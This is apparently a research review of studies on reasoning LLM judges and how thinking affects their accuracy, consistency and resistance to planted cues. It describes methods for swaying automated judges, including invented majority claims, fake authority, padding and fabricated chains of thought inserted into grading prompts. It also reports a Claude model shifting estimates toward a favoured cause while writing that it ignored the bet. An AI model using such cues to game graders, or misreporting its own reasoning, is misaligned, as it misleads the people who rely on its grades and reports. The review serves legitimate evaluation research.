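In 2025, Jayarao and colleagues ran Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench with thinking on and off, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The sampling settings differed slightly between the two modes because Qwen recommends different ones for each. RewardBench has four parts: ordinary chat, chat pairs that are hard to tell apart, safety (mostly whether a model rightly refuses a request), and reasoning (mathematics and code). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

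| Qwen 3 judge | Thinking | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4B | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Thinking raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7%, mostly through gains of about 19 points each on hard chat and reasoning. On hard chat, thinking corrected the model's verdict on 22.5% of pairs and turned a right verdict wrong on 4.0%. The smallest model scored below the 50% expected from guessing on hard chat and safety, with or without thinking, so thinking did not make up for a lack of basic ability.

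Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Having the 4B judge vote three times without thinking tripled the computation but raised accuracy on hard chat only from 60.1% to 61.7%. Thinking raised it to 78.8% with 1.9 times the computation. On safety, however, accuracy was higher with a written marking guide (95.3%) than with thinking (87.7%). The guide specifies what a proper refusal contains and which faults to penalize, while a judge that thinks without one has to come up with the criteria itself.

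Jayarao and colleagues ran the robustness tests only on the 4B model. They drew 1,000 pairs and added one cue at a time. The next table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Change to the material | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change places | 83.36 | 91.27 |
| "90% of people" prefer one assistant | 86.55 | 91.77 |
| Assistant named as ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert | 91.20 | 93.24 |
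| Assistant given a gender, race or health status | 87.80 | 93.19 |
| Irrelevant sentence about volunteering | 89.19 | 93.76 |
| Worse answer padded out | 73.86 | 83.48 |

Padding lowered consistency the most in both modes, and of the six changes it most resembles a persuasive answer. Jayarao and colleagues ran this test only on pairs with a checkable result. Turning thinking on raised average consistency from 73.86 to 83.48, which cut the number of changed verdicts by more than a third. Consistency was much higher on reasoning pairs, where it rose from 88.28 to 95.06, than on hard chat pairs, where it rose from 59.45 to 71.89. Even with thinking on, the judge changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the hard chat pairs.

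Some of this extra consistency may be less random variation between runs. Jayarao and colleagues report no second run without a cue, but the test with an irrelevant sentence, about an assistant who walks dogs at an animal shelter and is popular with the staff, comes close to one. Thinking raised consistency by 4.6 points in this test, nearly as much as the 5.2 points in the test with the majority claim. Compared with the shelter sentence, the majority claim lowered the judge's consistency by 2.6 points without thinking and 2.0 points with it. The shelter sentence is only a rough control because it is also flattering. Still, the comparison suggests that thinking made the judge steadier in general, and only slightly better at ignoring what most people supposedly believe.

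In one test, where a sentence identified an assistant as a well-known model or a human expert, thinking lowered the judge's consistency on hard chat from 85.68 to 83.69. It is not entirely clear what these figures measure, because Jayarao and colleagues call them consistency in their text and accuracy in a table caption.

### Where thinking pays and what it costs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested which tasks benefit from thinking by running Qwen 3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and the newer RewardBench 2. In non-thinking mode, they still prompted the judges to give a short explanation before the verdict, so they compared a little written reasoning with a lot.

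| Qwen 3 judge | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens used, relative to thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 times |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 times |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 times |

Thinking gave the largest accuracy gains for the money in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and in some cases thinking lowered accuracy. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. For example, knowledge questions make up half of JudgeBench but are not a separate category in the original RewardBench.

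These figures look much higher than the "under 2x" that Jayarao and colleagues report for thinking, but the two studies measure different things. Jayarao and colleagues estimate all the computation, including reading the prompt, which takes the same amount in both modes and makes up most of the total. Counting only the computation for writing the output, their 4B judge used between 3.6 and 7.3 times as much with thinking on, depending on the task. That fits with the token counts for the larger Qwen judges.

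Zhang and colleagues give a mathematics example in which thinking kept the judge from choosing a more detailed but wrong answer. The problem depends on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 up to 50, and 49 contributes a second factor because it is 7 × 7, so the total is eight. One answer miscounted the factors in 49 but gave a longer explanation, and the judge chose it for its detail when thinking was off. With thinking on, the judge did the calculation, found the mistake and chose the other answer.

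Thinking misled the judge on a medical question that required no calculation. The judge misread the question as mainly about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork, then marked down the correct answer for choosing a different option. Without thinking, the same judge had picked the correct answer, though partly because it was more detailed.

Switching thinking on only where it helps would save tokens, but the Qwen judges were poor at deciding when to do so. When Zhang and colleagues asked them whether they needed to think about each pair, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. A small network trained on earlier verdicts did better. It receives the question and both answers as lists of numbers, and switches thinking on for the pairs where it predicts a benefit, within a token budget. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B as the non-thinking judge and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as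 the thinking one, thinking about every pair gave 79.9% accuracy for 4.1 times the tokens, while using the network to choose gave 80.9% for 2.9 times the tokens. These two judges have different weights, so the comparison is less clean than the one with Qwen, but it again suggests that thinking leads the judge to get some verdicts wrong that it would otherwise get right.

### Turning up the effort on proofs

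In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested whether more thinking helps a judge that is already thinking. The test used proofs for olympiad problems that human experts had marked from 0 to 7. A judge received the problem, a reference solution and the proof, and gave its own mark. Grayzel counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass and measured how often the judge and the expert agreed on pass or fail.

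On a sample of 200 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.0% of the time at both its default and high settings. It used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at the default setting and about 10,400 at the high setting. The bill for the 200 proofs rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed between the two settings. Since agreement stayed the same, five must have gone from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. Grayzel ran each setting only once, so a repeat at the same setting might have changed as many verdicts.

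GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, behaved differently. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, its agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest. Most of these proofs deserved to fail, and a grader that failed all of them would have scored 0.685, a figure implied by the pass rates that Grayzel gives for the full benchmark and its other samples. At minimal effort, GPT-OSS-120B did little better than that. The 12-point rise is also much larger than the variation between repeated runs at the highest effort, where agreement ranged from 0.83 to 0.88.

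Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning effort depends on the model. The starting points may explain part of the difference, because Gemini's lower setting already included 2,400 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-OSS-120B began at minimal effort. Both results would follow if most of the benefit comes from the first stretch of thinking, but two models are too few to confirm this. The reference solution also matters, because a judge that has one can compare the proof with it step by step and has less to work out on its own.

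Neither comparison includes an answer written to mislead. Other researchers have varied reasoning effort on clinical notes with missing facts and in training with a reasoning judge.

### Decisions with an irrelevant cue

People often make worse decisions when they answer quickly and intuitively, and psychologists have long held that deliberate thought can correct this. If a model's reasoning works the same way, more of it should weaken the effect of irrelevant cues. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested that prediction on models making management decisions rather than grading answers. Like a judge facing a majority claim, these models had to ignore a detail that should not affect the answer.

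Kraishan used 30 short scenarios, five for each of six biases. In anchoring, a number in the prompt pulls an estimate towards it. In framing, a choice changes depending on whether the prompt describes the outcomes as gains or losses. The other four were loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan because of past investment), availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias. Each scenario had a plain version and a version with the cue, and the model answered both by choosing from a numbered scale. The bias score is

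s = k × (μT − μC) / (n − 1)

where μC is the average choice in the plain version, μT is the average choice with the cue, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction people usually do. Suppose an anchor moves the average choice from 5.0 to 6.6 on a scale with 11 options. The score is then 1.6 / 10 = 0.16, which is about the average that Kraishan found for anchoring.

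Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen answered each version ten times at each setting, for 12,350 calls in total. For each company, Kraishan compared a reasoning model with a related non-reasoning model, or with the same model with thinking off, measuring the size of the shift regardless of direction. The reasoning models were slightly more sensitive to the cues in all four families, by an average of 0.031, but this could easily be chance (p = .157, 95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). Reasoning could still reduce sensitivity slightly, but a large reduction is unlikely on these scenarios, since typical scores without reasoning were around 0.25.

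Unexpectedly, only anchoring shifted the models in the same direction as people. Framing shifted them the opposite way, with an average score of −0.34, so they seem to have overcorrected. An investigator who checked only for human-like framing would have missed this large effect. Someone who checked only whether a judge is persuaded by majority opinion could likewise miss a judge that marks an answer down for mentioning a majority, even though the irrelevant sentence affected its verdict.

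### Requested and actual thinking

Kraishan asked the reasoning models to use at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens and recorded how many they used. The table gives the averages per call.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
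| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The limit's effect varied by provider. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within every limit but never came close to the higher ones. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every positive setting, because OpenAI's reasoning models accept only an effort level and the service that passed on the requests converted all three limits to the same effort level. The limit did not constrain DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, which kept thinking even when it was zero, so Kraishan left those runs out of the analysis. R1 exceeded a limit of 1,024 tokens in 79% of calls.

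Plotting bias against the requested limit would therefore suggest that eight times as much thinking made no difference to GPT-5.1, when the model had in fact thought for the same length of time throughout. Kraishan avoided this by using the actual token counts. Even then, the size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as thinking increased. It rose slightly in GPT-5.1, but that model had only two real levels of thinking, so the rise mostly reflects the difference between off and on.

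The null result is also weak evidence about very long thinking, because actual token counts averaged at most about 3,400 for any scenario and setting. Among the judging studies, Grayzel's comparison for Gemini avoids the problem, because the recorded tokens did rise about fourfold.

Kraishan also tested a one-line instruction that told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring scenarios. The anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, but by an average of only 0.015, or roughly a tenth of the original effect. Five of the seven models improved. With only five scenarios, the result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .057). More thinking, by contrast, did not reliably lower anchoring. It may help to direct a model's attention to the source of a bias, much as the marking guide helped Jayarao and colleagues' judge on safety.

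### How a first guess can harden

More thinking can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, with no search tool or documents. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, and most could reply "I don't know".

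Switching thinking on often helped a lot. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 went from 20.1% correct with minimal reasoning to 41.4% at low effort, and its share of wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Raising the effort further left accuracy roughly flat for most of the models, and several gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b.

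Most of the increase in wrong answers came from questions that a model had declined to answer at lower effort. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, these accounted for 95% of the new wrong answers. The share of wrong answers is the share of questions attempted multiplied by the error rate on those attempts. Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right and 20 wrong. If it then thinks longer, attempts 70 and gets 21 right, its accuracy over all 100 questions rises only from 20% to 21%, but its wrong answers rise from 20 to 49. However, Grok-3 mini and one of the distilled R1 models gave fewer wrong answers after longer thinking, mainly because they declined more often.

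The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how the extra attempts come about. In one example, the model was asked when a researcher received an honour. At low effort it considered a few possibilities and gave up. At high effort it began with "maybe in 2005", then mentioned checking the person's CV and a list of award holders, though it had no access to either. It ended "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. The later reasoning added no new evidence, only invented details that supported the first guess. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people.

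On SimpleQA, the final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same guess falls earlier in percentage terms when the text is longer. A guess at token 100 is 45% of the way through 220 tokens, but 17% of the way through 580. The wrong answers also kept recurring after their first appearance, more often at high effort, which is stronger evidence.

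The paper includes a mathematical reason why thinking cannot supply a fact that a model lacks. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model and R̂ the answer it finally gives. Then

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Everything the model writes while thinking comes from the model itself, so its final answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the model already held. Thinking can still help it find or combine what it knows. If it knows nothing about a person's birthday, though, it can think for as long as it likes and will still be guessing among 365 days.

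In an experiment with GPT-5 mini on questions that require hard-to-find documents, more thinking with a search tool raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

Only part of this carries over to judges. A pairwise judge usually has to pick a winner, so longer thinking can't make it attempt more questions. But the judge can still form an early impression of an answer and then find reasons to support it. The medical item from Zhang and colleagues looks like such a case, since the judge's early misreading of the question shaped everything that followed. Nobody has shown how often this happens in grading, and the evidence from gpt-oss-20b is one model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its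 answers.

### Why longer reasoning can go with less bias

Researchers sometimes compare long and short runs of a model at the same setting instead of varying the setting. That can give a very misleading picture, as an experiment by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, makes clear. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that he had a bet with a friend, and that they would donate to a good cause if the estimate came out on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it came out on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when there was no bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side about half the time. The bias score is

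bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

The score is 0 if the bet doesn't affect a model's estimates and 1 if the estimates always favour the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

Betley and colleagues then sorted each model's runs into five groups by the length of the reasoning. In most models, the longer runs were less biased. They warn against concluding from this that thinking reduces bias, because models tended to reason longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold. When it fell on the good side, they were more likely to accept it and stop. A first estimate on the bad side can therefore cause both the long reasoning and the low bias score, because some of those long runs never reach an estimate on the good side.

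A made-up example shows how far the correlation can mislead. Suppose a model does 100 runs, and its first estimate is on the good side in 50 of them. It stops there in those 50, so these short runs have a bias of 2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 1. In the other 50 runs it keeps revising its estimate, and 30 of them end up on the good side, so these long runs have a bias of 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the model had always kept its first estimate, 50 of the 100 answers would have been on the good side and the bias would have been zero. With the extra thinking, 80 are on the good side and the bias is 0.6. In this example, extra thinking creates all of the bias, even though the bias in the long runs is four fifths lower than in the short ones.

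Something similar seems to happen in Claude models. Betley and colleagues traced the successive estimates within each run of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that they drifted up if a high number would help the good cause and down if a low one would. In one run of Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate had to be below 40 million to help the good cause. The model went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest best estimate. A reader who trusted the reasoning would have thought the result was unbiased.

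Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings, so more thinking does not always increase bias. The experimenter chose the setting before the model made its first estimate, so this comparison can support a claim about cause. The comparison between long and short runs happens to give a result in the same direction here, but it is less reliable and cannot support such a claim.

For judges, the confusion could run in either direction. A judge may keep looking for faults in an answer it is biased against until it finds one, and stop early when the answer it favours comes out ahead. It may also think longest about close pairs, where it is most likely to be wrong, which would make long thinking look harmful even if it helped. Betley and colleagues found favouritism in grading in another test, where AI coding agents graded a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled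 with the names of different ones. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

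## DeepSeek-R1 and o1 facing majority claims, cited authority and imitation reasoning

Turning thinking on made the small judges tested by Jayarao and colleagues steadier, but two other 2025 studies, both led by Qian Wang, had more mixed results. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (April 2025), Wang and colleagues exposed DeepSeek-R1 and a model distilled from it to majority claims and false authority. In *The Emperor's New Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Wang, Fan and colleagues then tested 17 models, including o1 and GPT-5, on text that imitates reasoning. Both papers say that reasoning models are often easier to sway than ordinary ones, but in their tables R1 mostly held up better than V3, its closest non-reasoning relative, while o1 often did worse than GPT-4o.

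### Ninety per cent of people

The April study uses eight sets of 100 items. Four are preference sets, in which each item is a pair of answers with one labelled as better. Emerton-DPO covers varied tasks, Orca-DPO covers academic questions, Py-DPO covers Python programs and Truthy-DPO covers factual accuracy. The other four sets contain exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with ten options. The model answers these questions itself instead of grading someone else's answers, so they test how it answers under pressure more than how it judges.

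For the majority test, Wang and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 90% of people believe the wrong option is better. The paper's prompt calls for a single-letter reply, so V3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning, while R1 and the distilled R1-70b reasoned before answering. The table shows robustness rates on the preference sets, and accuracy averaged over all four.

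| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.70 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.37 |
| R1-70b | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.68 → 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.66 |

The paper concludes from these figures that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to majority claims, then says in the next paragraph that the two kinds of model are about equally resilient. The matched pairs support neither statement. R1 had a higher robustness rate than V3 on all four sets, and R1-70b beat Llama 3.3 on three. On average, V3 lost 32.5 points of accuracy and R1 lost 20.5.

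Even so, R1 ended up no better than chance, and GPT-4o resisted far better without writing any reasoning. Which company made the model mattered more here than whether the model reasoned before answering.

The effect is much too lopsided to be random variation. On Emerton, R1 changed 38 of 100 verdicts and lost 36 points of accuracy, so 37 verdicts went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right.

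It is less obvious than the experiment assumes that a judge should ignore a majority claim. If the task is to pick the answer people prefer, a real poll is evidence, and the judge doesn't know that the experimenters invented this one. Some of the pairs are also very close. In one, the user asks for the best restaurant nearby. One answer says the assistant doesn't know the user's location but can search if given it, and the other explains that an AI has no physical location. The dataset labels the second as better, though plenty of people would choose the first. When the answers are this close, a naive judge has good reason to follow the poll, though a sceptical one would wonder why someone had put it in a grading prompt.

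The paper includes a condensed example of R1's reasoning in this test. Two answers state the same fact about a character called Corelli. R1 first notes that they match, then sees the poll's 90% figure and suspects it has missed something. It then finds that the endorsed answer provides more context. The poll changes which criteria the judge applies, but the final justification reads like an independent assessment.

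On the exam questions, the majority claim lowered average accuracy by only four points in mathematics and left it unchanged in chemistry. In both subjects, R1 again had higher robustness rates than V3, but R1-70b did worse than Llama 3.3. The history and psychology results for the two R1 models are unusable because each model's figures are identical in both subjects, probably through a copying error.

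### A citation and a professor

The authority test used different cues for the two kinds of data. On the preference sets, Wang and colleagues attached an invented reference, such as an Oxford University Press textbook, to the wrong answer. No judge lost more than four points of accuracy on any set, and on Emerton GPT-4o gained 14 points and R1 gained 13.

The paper suggests that a citation may prompt a model to check an answer more carefully. However, GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.80 on Emerton with the citation looks ordinary. Without any cue, it scored 0.66 in this experiment but between 0.76 and 0.80 in the study's other three. R1's 0.81 with the citation is harder to dismiss, since it scored between 0.67 and 0.73 in all four runs without a cue. R1 may have marked the answer down because of its odd reference.

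The cue was much stronger on the exam questions. It was a sentence attributing the wrong option to a named professor, described as a renowned expert at Harvard. The table shows accuracy before and after the cue, with the robustness rate in brackets.

| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 → 0.33 (0.51) | 0.51 → 0.20 (0.30) | 0.67 → 0.49 (0.62) | 0.78 → 0.66 (0.76) |
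| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 → 0.91 (0.92) | 0.91 → 0.78 (0.79) | 0.69 → 0.52 (0.70) | 0.82 → 0.70 (0.78) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.41 → 0.29 (0.46) | 0.40 → 0.20 (0.27) | 0.69 → 0.52 (0.69) | 0.76 → 0.70 (0.79) |
| R1-70b | 0.57 → 0.38 (0.34) | 0.40 → 0.38 (0.42) | 0.61 → 0.29 (0.32) | 0.71 → 0.45 (0.48) |

R1 had a higher robustness rate than V3 in every subject, but nearly all of its advantage was in mathematics and chemistry, where it can calculate the answer and find that the professor is wrong. Thinking made practically no difference where the answer depended on knowledge. In history, R1 lost 17 points and V3 lost 18, and in psychology both lost 12.

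One history question was about the long-term effects of Tsar Alexander II's emancipation of the serfs, and the professor's answer was that farming declined because serfs left the land. According to the paper's outline of its reasoning, R1 recalled that most serfs stayed in rural areas and doubted this answer. It then weighed that doubt against the professor's standing and chose the professor's answer, while still unsure of it.

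R1-70b did worse than Llama 3.3 in three of the four subjects, especially history, which suggests that copying R1's long reasoning into another model doesn't give that model R1's resistance to the cues. But the size of the gap is unreliable because R1-70b's scores are unstable even without a cue. Its accuracy on the history questions is 0.61 in this experiment, 0.53 in another and about 0.31 in a third. A model that varies this much will have a low robustness rate regardless of the cue.

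### The pull of the later answer

Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models favour whichever answer comes last. They suggest that a model trained on long reasoning treats earlier text as intermediate reasoning and the final text as the conclusion. R1 showed this preference on Emerton, where it was right on 60% of pairs when the better answer came first and on 85% when it came second.

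But V3 leans much further, with figures of 39% and 93% on the same set. Over the four preference sets, the gap averages 11 points for R1 and 34.5 for V3, so if R1's reasoning training changed this bias at all, it probably reduced it. The Llama pair fits the paper's idea slightly better. Llama 3.3 strongly favoured the first answer on Emerton, while R1-70b favoured the second on three of the four sets, though only by 5 to 11 points.

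Thinking helped more clearly against plain distraction. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about the better answer on Emerton ("Answer A will go hiking this weekend", or the same for B), V3 lost 30 points and R1 lost 12, while Llama 3.3 lost 20 and R1-70b lost 4.

To test the idea about conclusions, the researchers put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. They report that this made DeepSeek models more likely to favour the later answer, and they based their next study on it.

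### Six imitations of reasoning

That study's benchmark, THEATER, uses the same eight sources of questions but reduces the exam questions to a choice between the right answer and one wrong one. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 generate the six kinds of inserted text.

| Cue | Position | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Between the answers | "wait... wait..." |
| Thinking phrase | Between the answers | "Let me think" |
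| Reconsideration | Between the answers | "However, on second thought" |
| Shallow reasoning | After both answers | A statement that most experts favour the wrong answer |
| Deep reasoning | After both answers | A few steps of analysis that end at the wrong answer |
| Fake reflection | After both answers | A first choice of the right answer, then a change of mind |

The last three are fabricated chains of thought. They appear outside the answers, like notes from an earlier reader, so they differ from arguments that an answer includes in its own support.

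The phrases between the answers had modest effects. On the preference sets, average accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.66 for the ordinary models and from 0.69 to 0.64 for the reasoning models. Some models fell much more than average, including o1, which dropped from 0.79 to 0.65. The paper puts the reasoning models' robustness rate about 10% lower on average, but its breakdown by dataset gives an average gap of about five points, with a gap of ten only on Truthy-DPO.

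Fabricated reasoning lowered accuracy more. The next table gives accuracy on Truthy-DPO and the chemistry questions when the fabricated text was present. It covers three pairs of models, each from a single company, with the reasoning model listed second.

| Judge | Truthy, shallow | Truthy, deep | Truthy, reflection | Chemistry, shallow | Chemistry, deep | Chemistry, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
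| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| o1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

V3 scored 0.26 on chemistry questions with a fake reflection, where guessing would score 0.50, so it was following the fabricated text most of the time. R1 scored 0.84 on the same questions. On average, the reasoning models were 13 to 19 points more accurate than the ordinary models on chemistry. On Truthy-DPO, the two groups were level for deep reasoning, but the reasoning models were three to five points less accurate for the other two types. GPT-5 was among the most robust judges on Truthy-DPO, with the highest scores for deep reasoning and fake reflection, but it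 scored well below R1 on chemistry.

On Truthy-DPO, the most effective cue was "shallow reasoning", which says that experts or reliable sources favour an answer but gives no reasoning. Wang and colleagues take its success as evidence that simple fallacies persuade models better than elaborate ones. But the cue is another version of the majority claim from the April study, and R1 is about equally susceptible to both. The two cues that imitate a step-by-step argument were less effective.

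### Does more thinking make a judge easier to sway?

The THEATER study, listed in conference proceedings as *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias*, reports that models specialised in reasoning are more prone to being fooled by fake reasoning, which its abstract presents as a paradox. It proposes that their training teaches them to value text that looks like deliberation, whether or not it makes sense. This can easily be read to mean that more thinking makes a judge less robust.

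The study compares two groups of models that differ in size, maker and basic ability, rather than varying the amount of thinking. Four of the ten reasoning models are small or mid-sized models distilled from R1, and the reasoning group was less accurate on the preference sets before anyone added a cue. In the same-company pairs, R1 matched or beat V3 in all six columns of the table, while o1 did worse than GPT-4o in all six. The DeepSeek pair is the better test of reasoning training because R1 and V3 share a base model, while OpenAI has not disclosed how closely o1 is related to GPT-4o.

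The lower robustness rates also contain a lot of random variation. On Truthy-DPO, the reasoning models had an average robustness rate of 0.55 for the phrases placed between the answers, which means that 45 of every 100 verdicts changed. Their accuracy fell by only six to ten points, depending on whether one averages the individual results or uses the paper's summary figure, so roughly 18 to 20 of the 45 changes must have been from wrong to right. That many corrections would be expected from a judge that was partly guessing, but not from one that a phrase was drawing towards the wrong answer. A judge that tossed a coin each time would have a rate of 0.50. Across all eight datasets, the reasoning models changed their verdicts more often than the ordinary models but lost slightly less accuracy.

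In a separate test on history questions, inserting the words "let me think" lowers o1's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.83, while its robustness rate is 0.96. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because accuracy could not fall by 6 points if only 4% of the verdicts changed.

That test has a more basic weakness too, because the wrong option always came second. A fall in accuracy could mean that the phrase biases the judge towards the later answer or that it makes the judge more erratic. Putting the right answer second in half of the pairs would distinguish these explanations, since a bias towards the later answer would raise accuracy in that half. The fixed order can also inflate the score of a judge that favours the first answer. With these cues, o1-mini scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on Truthy-DPO, when most models scored between 0.4 and 0.8, but it may have done so by picking the first answer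 nearly every time.

The evidence for the mechanism is a few printed examples of reasoning in which the researchers marked expressions of doubt and confidence. In one, R1 judges whether the deep web is mostly illegal. It uses 291 words and expresses doubt twice without the cue, and uses 253 words and expresses no doubt with it. Two runs of the same prompt could easily differ by that much, and R1 reaches the right conclusion with and without the cue. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also does so in an example about proteins. In a chemistry example, the supposedly flawed reasoning supports neither of the two options and recommends Hess's law, a standard method that R1 also used without being told to.

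Later studies that compare models have the same problem. *Belief in Authority* (2026) reports that R1 agreed with authority figures more than GPT-4o did when several agents evaluated text together. But GPT-4o also resisted majority claims far better than V3, so the difference may come from DeepSeek's models in general.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, told 11 models that someone thought a certain exam answer was right, and varied that person's rank. On one set of medical questions, a wrong endorsement lowered a small R1 model's accuracy by two points when it came from a first-year student and by 36 when it came from a board-certified physician. They conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as ordinary ones. However, they read each answer directly from the model's output probabilities, so no model wrote any reasoning first. Even without an endorsement,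 the small R1 model scored only 0.276 on algebra problems, close to guessing. The experiment shows how strongly rank affects these models, but it doesn't test whether reasoning before answering protects them.

A better test compares the same model with and without reasoning. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models answered questions after seeing what other agents had chosen. They went along with a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when they answered straight away and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned first. Reasoning also largely removed the effect of whether the majority belonged to the model's own group. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the result agrees with the experiments that switched reasoning on and off in small Qwen judges. None of these comparisons supports the paradox for short or moderate amounts of thinking.

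### Judges of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated either of Wang's studies in full on current models. The closest study is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), which compares five LLM judges from 2026 with models built to return only a decision. It counts only changes beyond chance, a correction that both of Wang's studies needed. None of the five LLM judges showed a bias from answer order or majority claims. Reordering the answers changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 in older judges. Reactions to authority, however, had not weakened.

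One comparison in that paper may help explain why majority claims have become less effective. The claim changed 6 of 100 verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it, which give verdicts without explanations. The difference could come from the missing explanations, the extra training, or the different way of requesting and reading a verdict, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

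Answer order still matters in other tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows each pair of answers in both orders and measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. Its researchers predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. Reasoning and frontier models had less position bias than small, cheap ones. Scores ranged from 0.002 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

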